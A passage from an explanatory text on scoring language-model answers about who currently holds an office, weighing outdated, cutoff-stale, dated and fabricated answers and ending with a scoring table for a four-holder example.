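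News organisations judge such answers strictly. The EBU (2025) classed outdated information as a major accuracy problem in the broadcasters' audit, and it was among the most common problems, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI not a reliable source of news, EU media study says* (2025). DW counted the answer "Scholz" as a factual error, although he had left office only a month earlier. Whatever the model's training cutoff, that answer is wrong for a reader who wants to know who is chancellor.

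The argument in *HalluLens* doesn't excuse answering A in the four-holder example either. C had taken over two years before the cutoff, so the training data probably included C's name. Proving that it did is hard, especially when the developer hasn't released the data. *HalluHard* (2026) makes a related objection to defining hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, because an answer that contradicts Wikipedia doesn't necessarily contradict everything else in the data.

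*HalluHard* instead checks whether the model's knowledge or the documents in its prompt support the answer, and requires models to quote their sources word for word. That test can be too lenient for officeholders. A model could accurately quote a 2015 sentence that names A as the company's chief executive and still give an answer that is wrong today.

How lenient to be depends on what the score is for. If it measures how well an assistant informs people, researchers should give A, B and C no marks in 2026. If it measures what a model learned from its training data, they can accept C but have no reason to accept A or B. In both cases, they can record the kind of error separately from the mark, using only the dates in the holder timeline. They should leave the cause open until further checks narrow it down.

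An answer that includes its own date should be scored separately from a bare name. "C was chief executive at the end of 2023" is true, though it doesn't answer a question about 2026. Giving it the same score as "C" alone would not reward a model for indicating that its information is old.

The table applies these rules to the four-holder example, with the question asked in 2026. The decayed scores use each person's last full year in office, which is 2019 for A, 2021 for B and 2024 for C. Answering D fails the test at the cutoff, which makes that test unsuitable for an assistant that can search the web.

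| Answer | Correct in 2026? | Correct at the cutoff? | Decayed score for 2026 | Matches a key from 2019? | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0.21 | yes | earlier-holder answer |
| B | no | no | 0.33 | no | earlier-holder answer |
| C | no | yes | 0.64 | no | cutoff-stale answer |
| "C, at the end of 2023" | true but not current | yes | 0.64 | no | dated answer |
| D | yes | no | 1.00 | no | correct answer |
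| E | no | no | 0 | no | fabricated answer |
| "I don't know" | no | no | 0 | no | declined |
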